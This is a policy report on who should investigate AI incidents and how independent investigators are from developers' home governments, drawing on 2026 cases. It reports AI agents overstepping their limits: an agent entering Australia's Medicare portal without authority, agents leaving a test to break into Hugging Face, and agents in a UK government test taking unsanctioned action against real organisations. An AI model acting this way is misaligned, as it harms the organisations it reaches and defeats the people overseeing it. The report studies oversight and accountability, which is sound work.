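# Who should investigate AI incidents: independence from the developer's home government

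## What is an AI incident investigation, and whom must it be independent of?

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into how an AI system came to cause harm or to act outside the limits people had set for it. After a train crash or a factory explosion, the wreckage lies where the harm happened, so local authorities can usually examine it. With AI, the harm can occur in one country while a company in another holds the evidence. In June 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) belonging to the American company OpenAI got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepted that its models had no authority for such access. Australian officials could examine the portal, but OpenAI held the model and the logs of what the agent had done. The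 United States government has the most direct legal power over OpenAI, which has its headquarters there, but the country also stands to gain from the company's success. The government best placed to obtain the evidence may therefore have something to lose from it, and it is far from obvious who else could investigate.

### What counts as an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies that drafts common standards for its members, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm (*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, 2024). Harm here means injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard" instead.

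Investigators have reason to define an AI incident more broadly, as any event where an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its authorised limits in a way that could have caused harm. A definition limited to actual harm would have left little to investigate in the Medicare case, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patient records and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor.

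*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes settling in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier system (one that matches or exceeds the most capable systems in existence), its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence under each claim, that the system poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a large cyberattack. An incident is then any event that weakens one of those claims, so near misses count too, as they do in nuclear power and aviation. This is a problem for independence, because the developer writes the case and its choice of claims shapes what it must later report. Ortega also confines the proposal to publicly deployed systems, which excludes the internal agent in the Medicare case, but allows that the method could extend to internal systems.

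*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, points out that AI incidents are hard to distinguish from ordinary security failures. An agent can do damage through an ordinary tool, or by faithfully carrying out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the Medicare portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. If that is right, a good part of the failure was a badly configured website. The label tends to determine whether the investigator is a cybersecurity agency used to finding server vulnerabilities or a body able to examine why the model exploited one.

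### From notice to follow-up

An investigator must first learn of an incident, and the developer may be the only party that knows about it. OpenAI agreed before an Australian inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without its own email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI sent that email to an inbox for public tip-offs about four weeks after its security team had documented the event, according to papers tabled in parliament (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Ortega's proposal would require a developer to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Such a deadline doesn't help with incidents that the developer has missed or misread.

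The next step is to preserve the evidence, which is mostly data that people and automatic systems routinely overwrite. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that someone with full access should compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and of the training data, sign both, and save the intermediate copies of the model. Any later change to a file would then alter its fingerprint. Someone with partial access can at least copy the logs and the documents the system was drawing on, and freeze its settings.

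What an investigator can find out depends on how much of the system it may see. With white-box access, an investigator can examine the model's weights and internal activity. With black-box access, it can only enter inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access lies between them and might include logs and settings but not weights. *AI Forensics* works through an incident in which a firm has deployed a model that it does not hold. The firm can collect its prompts, its customers' interaction history and the record of each tool the system called. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over, and must ask for the rest. In the Medicare case, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs by 25 September, as Martin reported, so outside researchers were using archived copies of a web page to argue over what the agent had done.

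Reconstruction means working out the sequence of events and its causes, often by running the system again under the same conditions. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the investigator needs the exact version of the model and system, and a log of changes to judge whether a recent update introduced the fault. In severe cases the investigator may also need the scaffolding code (the software around the model that gives it tools and memory) and grey- or white-box access to the model, perhaps on the developer's premises. The depth of access limits the strength of the conclusion. With white-box access, an analyst can compare the weights of two versions or trace a behaviour back to training data. With black-box access, according to *AI Forensics*, an analyst can expect only a partial reconstruction and a probable attribution of cause. Even full access has limits. Ortega cautioned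 in 2025 that no tool could reliably extract a model's reasons for a given output.

The findings state what happened and why. Several bodies may contribute to them, but the lead investigator is the one that controls the evidence, directs the inquiry and signs the final report. Most disputes about who should investigate are about who should hold that position. Whether to publish the findings is a separate decision. Australia's government released 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare case but withheld the report itself, so readers cannot see what the reviewers found. The prime minister suggested this was due to national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

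Follow-up is the last stage and the easiest to neglect. Somebody has to check whether the developer, and other developers with the same weakness, have made the changes. Ortega would let the investigating agency order every relevant developer to make them. Other designs let the investigator only recommend changes, and rely on a regulator or public pressure to get developers to make them.

### Finding causes and finding fault

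A safety investigation is meant to establish why something failed so that it does not happen again, and it does not assign blame. An enforcement investigation determines whether somebody broke a law, and can end in orders, fines or prosecution. Both may start from the same logs, but they treat the people involved very differently. An engineer who thinks her account could convict her, or cost her employer a large fine, will say as little as possible.

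Many industries, most famously aviation, therefore separate safety investigation from punishment and liability. When Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board in 1990, it gave the board power to investigate explosions and toxic releases but not to issue fines, and it barred litigants from using the board's conclusions in suits for damages. The UK's Health and Care Act 2022 provides a related protection by forbidding safety investigators in the English health service, with some exceptions, from disclosing what they gather. One reason for such rules is to encourage witnesses to be candid. Another is that a serious failure can happen without any breach of the law, in which case an inquiry designed to find breaches will have nothing to report. The law itself may also be part of the cause, and a regulator that investigates is badly placed to say so.

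Separation has drawbacks. People who suffered harm usually want someone to answer for it, and a report that names no culprit can look like a favour to the company. Two inquiries may also compete for the same witnesses and files. Australia seems to be heading for a compromise. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that disclose incidents promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which would encourage candour but sacrifice some enforcement. The police had opened no criminal investigation into the Medicare case, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under Ortega's design, a single agency would both establish the cause and impose the remedy. That is quicker, but the agency might later have to judge whether a fix it had ordered had failed.

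### Whose incident is it?

Up to three kinds of state can claim an interest in an AI incident. The home government is the government of the country where the developer is headquartered. It usually has the least legal difficulty summoning executives, searching offices and compelling documents. An affected state is another country whose people, firms or public systems the incident harmed or reached, as Australia was in June 2026. It has access to the victims and the damaged systems, but often to little else.

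The market state is a country where the developer sells its product. It has leverage because a company must accept its rules to sell there. The European Union uses this leverage as a bloc. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established, and also covers systems whose outputs people use within the EU. A market state's leverage is strongest over products on sale. An agent that escapes its limits during a company's internal testing may reach a country where the company never sold it, and a law written for products on the market does not fit this case well.

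One country can fill all three roles. If an American model disrupts an American hospital, for example, the question of foreign participation may never come up. Incidents are harder when the roles fall to different countries.

### Independent of whom?

People often call an investigator "independent" without saying of whom. For AI incidents, at least four relationships matter, and an investigator can be independent in some but not others.

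- Independence from the company. The investigator takes no money from the developer, expects no future contract or job, and does not depend on the developer's goodwill for evidence. The last condition is the hardest to meet.
- Independence from the regulator whose rules may have failed. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute, which sits inside the industry department, assess models independently. If a model that the institute had assessed later caused an incident, an investigation by the institute would be partly an investigation of its own work.
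- Independence from the home government as a whole. An agency can be separate from the regulator and still answer to the same president or cabinet, who may appoint its head, set its budget and care a good deal about how the country's AI industry is doing.
- Independence from rival governments. A competitor state might welcome a damning report on a foreign developer, or use the inquiry to learn how the model works. White-box access gives the best evidence of causes, and it is also the access that a home government will be most reluctant to give to anyone with ties to a rival.

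The members of Australia's own review, for example, came from Australian public bodies, so neither OpenAI nor the United States government had any say over their careers or budgets. But Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists those bodies, and they included Services Australia, which ran the breached portal, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which has its own cybersecurity duties. When the recommendations came out, the defence minister said the report made clear that the agencies overseeing cybersecurity were among the best in the world. He may well be right, but the report is unpublished, so nobody outside government can tell whether the reviewers tested that judgement or assumed it.

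### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

The standard terms for doubts of this kind come from the OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* (2003). A public official has a conflict of interest when private interests could improperly influence how the official performs public duties. The conflict is actual if the official already has the relevant duties, and potential if it would arise only once the official took them on. It is apparent, or perceived, if the interest seems able to influence the official's work but in fact cannot.

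An investigator who owns shares in an AI developer has an actual conflict of interest if she is running the inquiry into that developer. Her conflict is potential if she works on ferry accidents but her agency might reassign her to AI incidents next year. It is apparent if she sold the shares before she took the job but newspapers still report that she owns them. She has done nothing wrong in any of these cases. A conflict of interest comes from a person's or institution's position, so one can argue that a home government has a conflict without accusing it of a cover-up, and a clean record does not prove that there was no conflict.

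The OECD's definition does not fit governments neatly, though, because it concerns an official's private interests. A state's interest in a successful AI industry is public, since it includes tax revenue, jobs and military advantage, and a minister who wants the national champion to do well may be doing what voters asked for. The government's duty to promote the industry conflicts with its duty to investigate the industry's failures honestly, and the usual remedies work less well against this kind of conflict. An official who owns shares can sell them or step aside, but a government cannot step aside from its own economy. It can only hand the inquiry to someone else, which is called a delegated review, or separate the people who promote the industry from the people who investigate it. A perceived conflict is also harder to dispel across a border, since foreigners have little means of checking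 whether that separation is maintained.

### Three yardsticks

An investigation can be fully independent and still be useless, so comparing possible investigators requires weighing their incentives, capacity and legitimacy together.

An investigator's incentives are what it stands to gain or lose from each possible finding, in money, careers, reputation or national advantage. They can push it towards harshness as easily as leniency. A useful test is to ask whom an accurate report would embarrass.

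Capacity means the legal powers, technical skill, staff and access to evidence that an investigation requires. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An outside team of ordinary size would have to rely on the company's own search of that data. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called for defined capability requirements for people who investigate serious AI incidents, and its chief executive asked where those people were in the government's plan.

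Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to define. An investigator is legitimate to the extent that those affected have reason to accept its authority and findings, whether or not they like them. Political theorists have worked on this problem mostly for international institutions, where no single electorate can confer authority. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from decisions that reflect what the governed want, from output legitimacy, which comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is competent, open and accountable, and gives those concerned a hearing.

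Applied to investigations, this gives three separate grounds. The first is consent, meaning that the states concerned agreed to the investigator. The second is fair procedure, which includes letting the affected state see the evidence and the developer answer the findings. The third is good results, meaning that the report identifies the true causes and somebody acts on them. The theory fits only loosely, since Scharpf had in mind citizens who share a political community, not governments that sign agreements.

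In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that state consent alone does not make an institution legitimate, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states often agree for lack of a real alternative. They require the continuing consent of democratic states, but also that an institution avoid serious injustices, live up to its own stated purposes and procedures, and deliver benefits that the feasible alternatives would not. It must also release enough reliable information for outsiders to judge whether it meets those conditions. The comparison with feasible alternatives matters a great deal for AI incidents, because a home government's inquiry with an obvious conflict of interest might still be the most legitimate one available if every other candidate would have to work without the logs.

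Schmidt argues that good process cannot make up for a lack of consent or for poor results, while a biased or incompetent process can discredit both. An investigator who consults everybody but names the wrong cause has failed. The affected state may also reject a report that names the right cause if the investigator turns out to have had an undisclosed tie to the developer.

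## Why might a home government be too soft, or too hard, on its own developer?

Most of a home government's ties to its AI developers give it reasons to go easy on them. It collects taxes from them, its agencies use their models, and it wants them to stay ahead of foreign competitors. But a government can also punish a company it has quarrelled with, or overreact to a fault because it affects national security. Most of the evidence of both comes from the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. In June 2026, US officials were discussing shareholdings in AI companies while also restricting Anthropic's best models.

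### Money

Every government loses at least tax revenue and jobs when a large domestic company does badly. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, at valuations that might reach about $1 trillion each. An investigator with a damning report ready a week before such a sale, and her minister, would both know how much money publishing it could cost.

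A government has a more direct interest in a developer if it owns shares in it. By late 2026 the US government held stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the money bought a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. None of the companies CBS News lists develops frontier models, but the administration has considered going further.

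The idea came at least partly from the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched it to President Trump in 2025. CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* summarises a report by the news outlet NOTUS, which Reuters could not confirm, that by June 2026 officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares to the government. Anthropic was not in such talks. *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, adds that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake. When TIME asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, 5% would be worth $70 billion, about seven times what the government had committed to all its equity stakes by February.

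Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Under Bessent's plan especially, voters as well as the treasury might press for leniency. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor he expected no normal dividends from these companies for a very long time. If he is right, the value of a stake would depend on the share price, which is the first thing a bad report would lower.

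Thubron notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* that critics warn the government would become both shareholder and regulator. He adds that the government's stake in Intel came without board seats. That limits its influence over the company, but a shareholder without board seats still loses as much as any other when the share price falls. An owner who plans to hold the shares for decades has a reason to find dangerous faults early, but a frank private briefing would satisfy that interest, and the public might never hear about it.

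### Defence and rivalry

A government that relies on a model for its own defence can't easily declare the model unsafe. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires officials to widen access to cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate, for government agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals. Suppose one of those models escaped from a test and attacked a foreign company. If the investigator traced the fault to the model itself, the government would have to consider whether to remove the model from its own networks. An explanation that blamed the set-up of the test would be far more convenient for the government.

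Agencies within one government may want different findings. According to a TechSpot headline linked from Thubron's article, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic while the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was using the company's technology. An inquiry led by the Pentagon might well lean a different way from one led by the NSA.

Rivalry with China gives the US government another reason to be lenient. The executive order lists "our global AI dominance" among the things that government cybersecurity work should enhance. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration planned to designate more than two dozen AI "national champions", including OpenAI and Anthropic, and help them expand overseas against Chinese competitors. Reuters could not verify the report (CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national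 champions'*). If the plan goes ahead, the government will be recommending these companies to foreign buyers, which would make it awkward to publish a detailed account of their failures.

Rivalry can also make a government strict. Officials who worry mainly about China have reason to be lenient about a failure that leaves the national lead intact, and very strict about one that might give China a new capability. In both cases, they give little weight to the losses of other states affected by the failure.

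### Political and personal ties

The interests described so far are the state's, but Trump also has a private one. His financial disclosures show tens of millions of dollars in shares of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. CBS News reported that the White House had been instrumental in returning Jensen Huang to his post as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Trump was weighing a federal stake in the company. A White House spokesman denied any conflict and said that outside financial institutions manage the president's investments independently. If they do, the conflict may be only apparent in the OECD's sense. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute replied that the appearance was bad enough.

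Ties of this kind can be political as well as financial. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes posts in which Trump called the idea that AI will take over a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An official who found that an AI agent had escaped its developer's control would be contradicting the head of her own government. She would also know that Altman can take his ideas directly to the president.

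### Investigating a model the government has already tested

Executive Order 14409 also sets up a voluntary review of new models, without creating a mandatory licence. The director of the NSA consults other officials and uses a classified set of tests to decide how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

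The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order's 30 days is much closer to those officials' figure. Shorter access gives testers less time to find faults.

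If a reviewed model later caused an incident, an investigator would have to ask whether the NSA had set its threshold too high, whether the testers had missed a warning, and whether the incident began with a partner that the government had helped choose. Officials would be judging their own work, and a foreign investigator could not check the threshold because the tests behind it are classified. Developers are likely to cite the testing in their own defence, although the government could reply that it never approved anything, since the review does not end in a licence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had both helped test the model's safeguards for weaknesses before launch.

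The overlap is worst in the Commerce Department. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which did similar testing until officials told it to stop while they implemented the order, Semafor reported. Lutnick, who runs the department, also negotiated government stakes in other companies and took charge of the export controls on Anthropic. A Commerce inquiry into an AI incident could therefore involve people responsible for testing, government stakes and export controls, all of whom answer to him.

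In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to investigate one of its own tests, in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and the other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI was running without the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's summary describes one challenge, but its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), mentions two. The technical paper also says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe.

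AISI had published all this by 5 August, about a week after the activity ended, which is good evidence that a government body will sometimes report its own embarrassments promptly and with numbers. But AISI had fairly little to lose by being candid, because nobody was hurt and both models came from American companies. It also chose what to emphasise. It stressed that it had contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active from 25 to 28 July. Most of the figures are about what the models did, whereas an outside investigator might have started with why a test let them reach real targets.

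### When the government is too hard

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

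Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it saw had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but outside lawyers also found the action unusual. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export. The firm did see a factual basis for worrying that foreign military intelligence might misuse the models, but it found no precedent for extending that worry to every foreigner in the world.

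The evidence that the order was retaliation is thin, although Anthropic had been at odds with the White House for much of the year and, unlike OpenAI, had not been discussing a government stake. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) stressed that almost everything known at the time was second-hand. Another company had reported the jailbreak to officials, and one report based on a single source said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised that concern with it.

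The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that revenge alone doesn't explain its actions against Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. A government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to hold back Anthropic's main competitor. Still, the government made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order backed by penalties. It did not publish its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated the two companies differently because of the risks or because of its relationships with them.

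The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. Investors had warned that the freeze gave Chinese competitors time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. When he announced the reversal, Lutnick spoke of strengthening American leadership in AI. Rivalry with China, which may have helped bring on the controls, also gave him a reason to drop them.

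According to Lutnick, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, to work with the US government on standards and releases, and to tell it about malicious activity. None of those promises was made to another government, although the order had cut off users all over the world. So a home government can be very hard on its developer without acting on behalf of the people abroad who are affected by the developer's systems.

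Harsh treatment can also make later investigations harder. A company that expects the government to shut down its product worldwide over one disclosed flaw will hesitate to disclose the next. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". A developer whose customer list depends on officials' goodwill is also poorly placed to contest their findings.

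### What pushes a home government towards candour

Domestic victims probably put the most pressure on a home government, because they can sue and lobby, and those who are people rather than companies can vote. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Australians whose health system an American agent has entered can't vote in US elections and must rely on their own government to press their case.

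Foreign customers have a different kind of leverage. Anthropic, for example, has announced that the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will give 50,000 employees in 56 countries access to Claude. Such buyers want to know that somebody will find and fix dangerous faults, so a government that wants its national champions to sell abroad has some reason to produce credible reports. The incentive is weaker if buyers can't tell a thorough report from a whitewash, or have no comparable product to switch to.

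Other branches of government can force the executive to disclose what it would rather keep quiet. Members of both parties cited the Hugging Face incident in calling for new laws. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require "kill switches" that would shut models down quickly. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wanted more resources for CAISI. FedScoop doubted that the Republican majorities would investigate at the request of left-leaning groups, but Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. DeHaven expects that in 2027 they will examine the government's shareholdings. Legislators from the opposing party are biased too, since they gain from embarrassing the president, but they also have a strong motive to obtain documents.

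The courts can also act as a check on the government. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the export controls, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A bill that Anthropic drafted would narrow this kind of check. According to Truthout, citing Politico, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a dangerous model, and only if the model risked causing at least $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. No other federal agency could bring the case if the department was reluctant.

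### A simple model of candour

These pressures can be put into a small model. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that a home government has a true but damaging finding about its own developer and must decide whether to publish it. Four quantities matter, along with one probability:

- *H* is the future harm, worldwide, that publication would prevent, and *a* is the share of it that would have fallen at home.
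- *L* is the home country's loss from the adverse finding, for example in share values and exports.
- *p* is the probability that a suppressed finding surfaces anyway.
- *R* is the full cost to the government if that happens, including both the finding and the scandal over hiding it.

Publishing is worth *aH* − *L* to the government, and suppressing is worth −*pR*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. The government therefore does better by publishing if *aH* + *pR* > *L*, or equivalently if *p* > (*L* − *aH*)/*R*. With *H* = 100, *a* = 0.2, *L* = 30 and *R* = 40, it should publish only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 0.25.

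| Change to the example | Candour pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| All the harm falls abroad (*a* = 0) | 0.75 |
| Half the harm falls at home (*a* = 0.5) | Pays at any *p* |
| A government stake raises *L* to 45 | 0.625 |
| A larger stake raises *L* to 65 | Never pays |

The government in this example counts only harm at home, so it has the least reason to be honest about incidents that hurt only foreigners. If it owns a large enough share of the developer, it can be better off suppressing an incident even when the truth is certain to come out.

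A parallel foreign inquiry works by raising *p*, the probability that a suppressed finding is exposed. Suppose that leaks, lawsuits and legislators at home would expose it with probability 0.15. That is below 0.25, so the government keeps quiet. If an affected state then opens its own inquiry, with an independent 0.2 chance of finding the same thing, the finding stays hidden only if both routes fail. *p* becomes 1 − (0.85 × 0.8) = 0.32, and the government does better to disclose. The foreign inquiry can therefore change the government's choice even if it finds nothing. But if its own chance of discovery were below about 0.12, *p* would stay under 0.25 and the government would still keep quiet. An affected state without the developer's logs, as Australia was in the Medicare case, might well have less than that chance.

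The model treats the government as one person who bears all the consequences, but a minister may benefit from silence now and leave a successor to face the scandal. It also allows only publication or suppression, although governments often release recommendations without the evidence, or classify the awkward parts. The two chances of exposure may not be independent, since a foreign inquiry often starts from a domestic leak. The model also assumes that the government knows of the finding, which the developer may have hidden from it.

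It also doesn't cover false findings. If a government would enjoy embarrassing a developer it dislikes, *L* is negative. The government then gains from publishing at any *p*, and publishing would be just as attractive if the finding were wrong. Raising the chance of exposure helps prevent cover-ups, but a developer needs published reasons and a chance to answer them as protection against unfair severity.

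### Other homes

The same factors vary in other countries. The points below are inferred from how each home country's government is set up, and they do not show that any of these governments has hidden or invented a finding. Older industries have a longer record of how regulators treat domestic firms.

In China, no opposition party can win control of the legislature and demand the files, so *p* depends more on foreign inquiries and leaks. Chinese officials would also worry that an honest report would help American competitors, just as Washington worries about helping Chinese ones. Gulf states that fund their own developers have a more direct problem, because a bad finding would lose public money and the officials who approved the spending may have to explain the loss.

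France is home to Mistral, which is much smaller than its American competitors. A country with one prominent developer has more reason to protect it than a country with several, because no domestic rival would pick up the lost business. France shares its market with the rest of the European Union, whose AI rules also apply to Mistral. EU investigators would weigh harm in every member state, which in the model means a larger *a*. But European officials may also want a European developer to succeed, so moving the inquiry from the French government to the EU would reduce the bias, though probably not remove it.

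California's state government is also a home government for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there. It depends on the industry for tax revenue and jobs, perhaps more heavily than Washington does, but it doesn't equip an army or impose export controls. A California inquiry might therefore be soft when an employer's future was at stake, but fairly frank about a failure that federal security agencies wanted to keep secret. It would also raise *p* for Washington in much the same way as a foreign inquiry would, with the advantage that the state has jurisdiction over the company's offices.

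## Who investigated when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026?

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In July, hundreds of them left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI therefore had to answer to the Australian government over the first incident and to its home government over the second. The United States had legal power over OpenAI, and Hugging Face was also an American company. Australia had the breached portal but not the agent's logs.

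### The United States and the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed the July breach on the 21st and began investigating it jointly with Hugging Face. On 30 July a coalition of AI policy, safety and research groups wrote to the White House to ask for an independent investigation. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, they wanted the administration to work with independent auditors to find out how the breach had happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and how to prevent a repeat. This request closely matches the definition of a safety investigation. The coalition also hoped the findings would lead to a rules-based process for assessing the most capable models, building on Trump's June executive order.

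The public interest groups that wrote to Congress the next day blamed OpenAI more directly. They argued that the incident resulted from the company's choices about the agents' objectives and safeguards, FedScoop reported. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and the Alliance for Secure AI signed both letters, neither of which required anyone to act.

It is unclear whether any part of the executive branch then opened a safety investigation. The administration's public response mostly concerned future models. It had reportedly just finished its framework for voluntary testing when the letters arrived. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord committing the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,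 objected that companies could stop being "morally bound" by it, as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). Days before the signing, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had an inquiry under way. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can order a company to produce documents and ask a court to enforce the order, so it had more formal power than anyone else in Washington who was asking questions. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. An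 FTC inquiry is also an enforcement investigation, in which the agency would normally ask whether a company had misled people or treated them unfairly. That leaves out much of what the coalition wanted to know about why the agents behaved as they did.

Congress began by sending letters. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent Altman 16 questions and asked for answers and a wide range of documents by 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley opened his inquiry in response to OpenAI's own report on the breach, and complained that the company had "redacted many important details". According to CNA, he also called it reckless to continue the test after detecting rogue behaviour. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate queries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on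 breach of AI startup* (2026). A team from METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, had also examined the breach, but Solender and Curi describe that work as incomplete and limited in scope.

A senator's letter is only a request. Congress can compel evidence with a subpoena, but Hawley had not issued one. OpenAI's answers do not seem to have become public. Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the answers were due, so the senators may not have had them by then. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about incidents, and several senators agreed. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

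Hawley was by then more interested in liability. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he outlines a bill that would make companies pay for harm done by agents they designed recklessly. Lawsuits under such a law could uncover some of what an investigator would look for, because each side in an American civil suit can demand documents from the other. But only victims who sued would get the documents, and many companies would settle before a court made them public.

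California made the firmest demand. At the end of September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A company that ignores a subpoena can expect a court to order it to comply. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

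Bonta's investigation has limits too. It is an enforcement investigation, which usually makes people less candid. He can enforce only the laws that apply in California, and the federal government has been trying to reduce their number. Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

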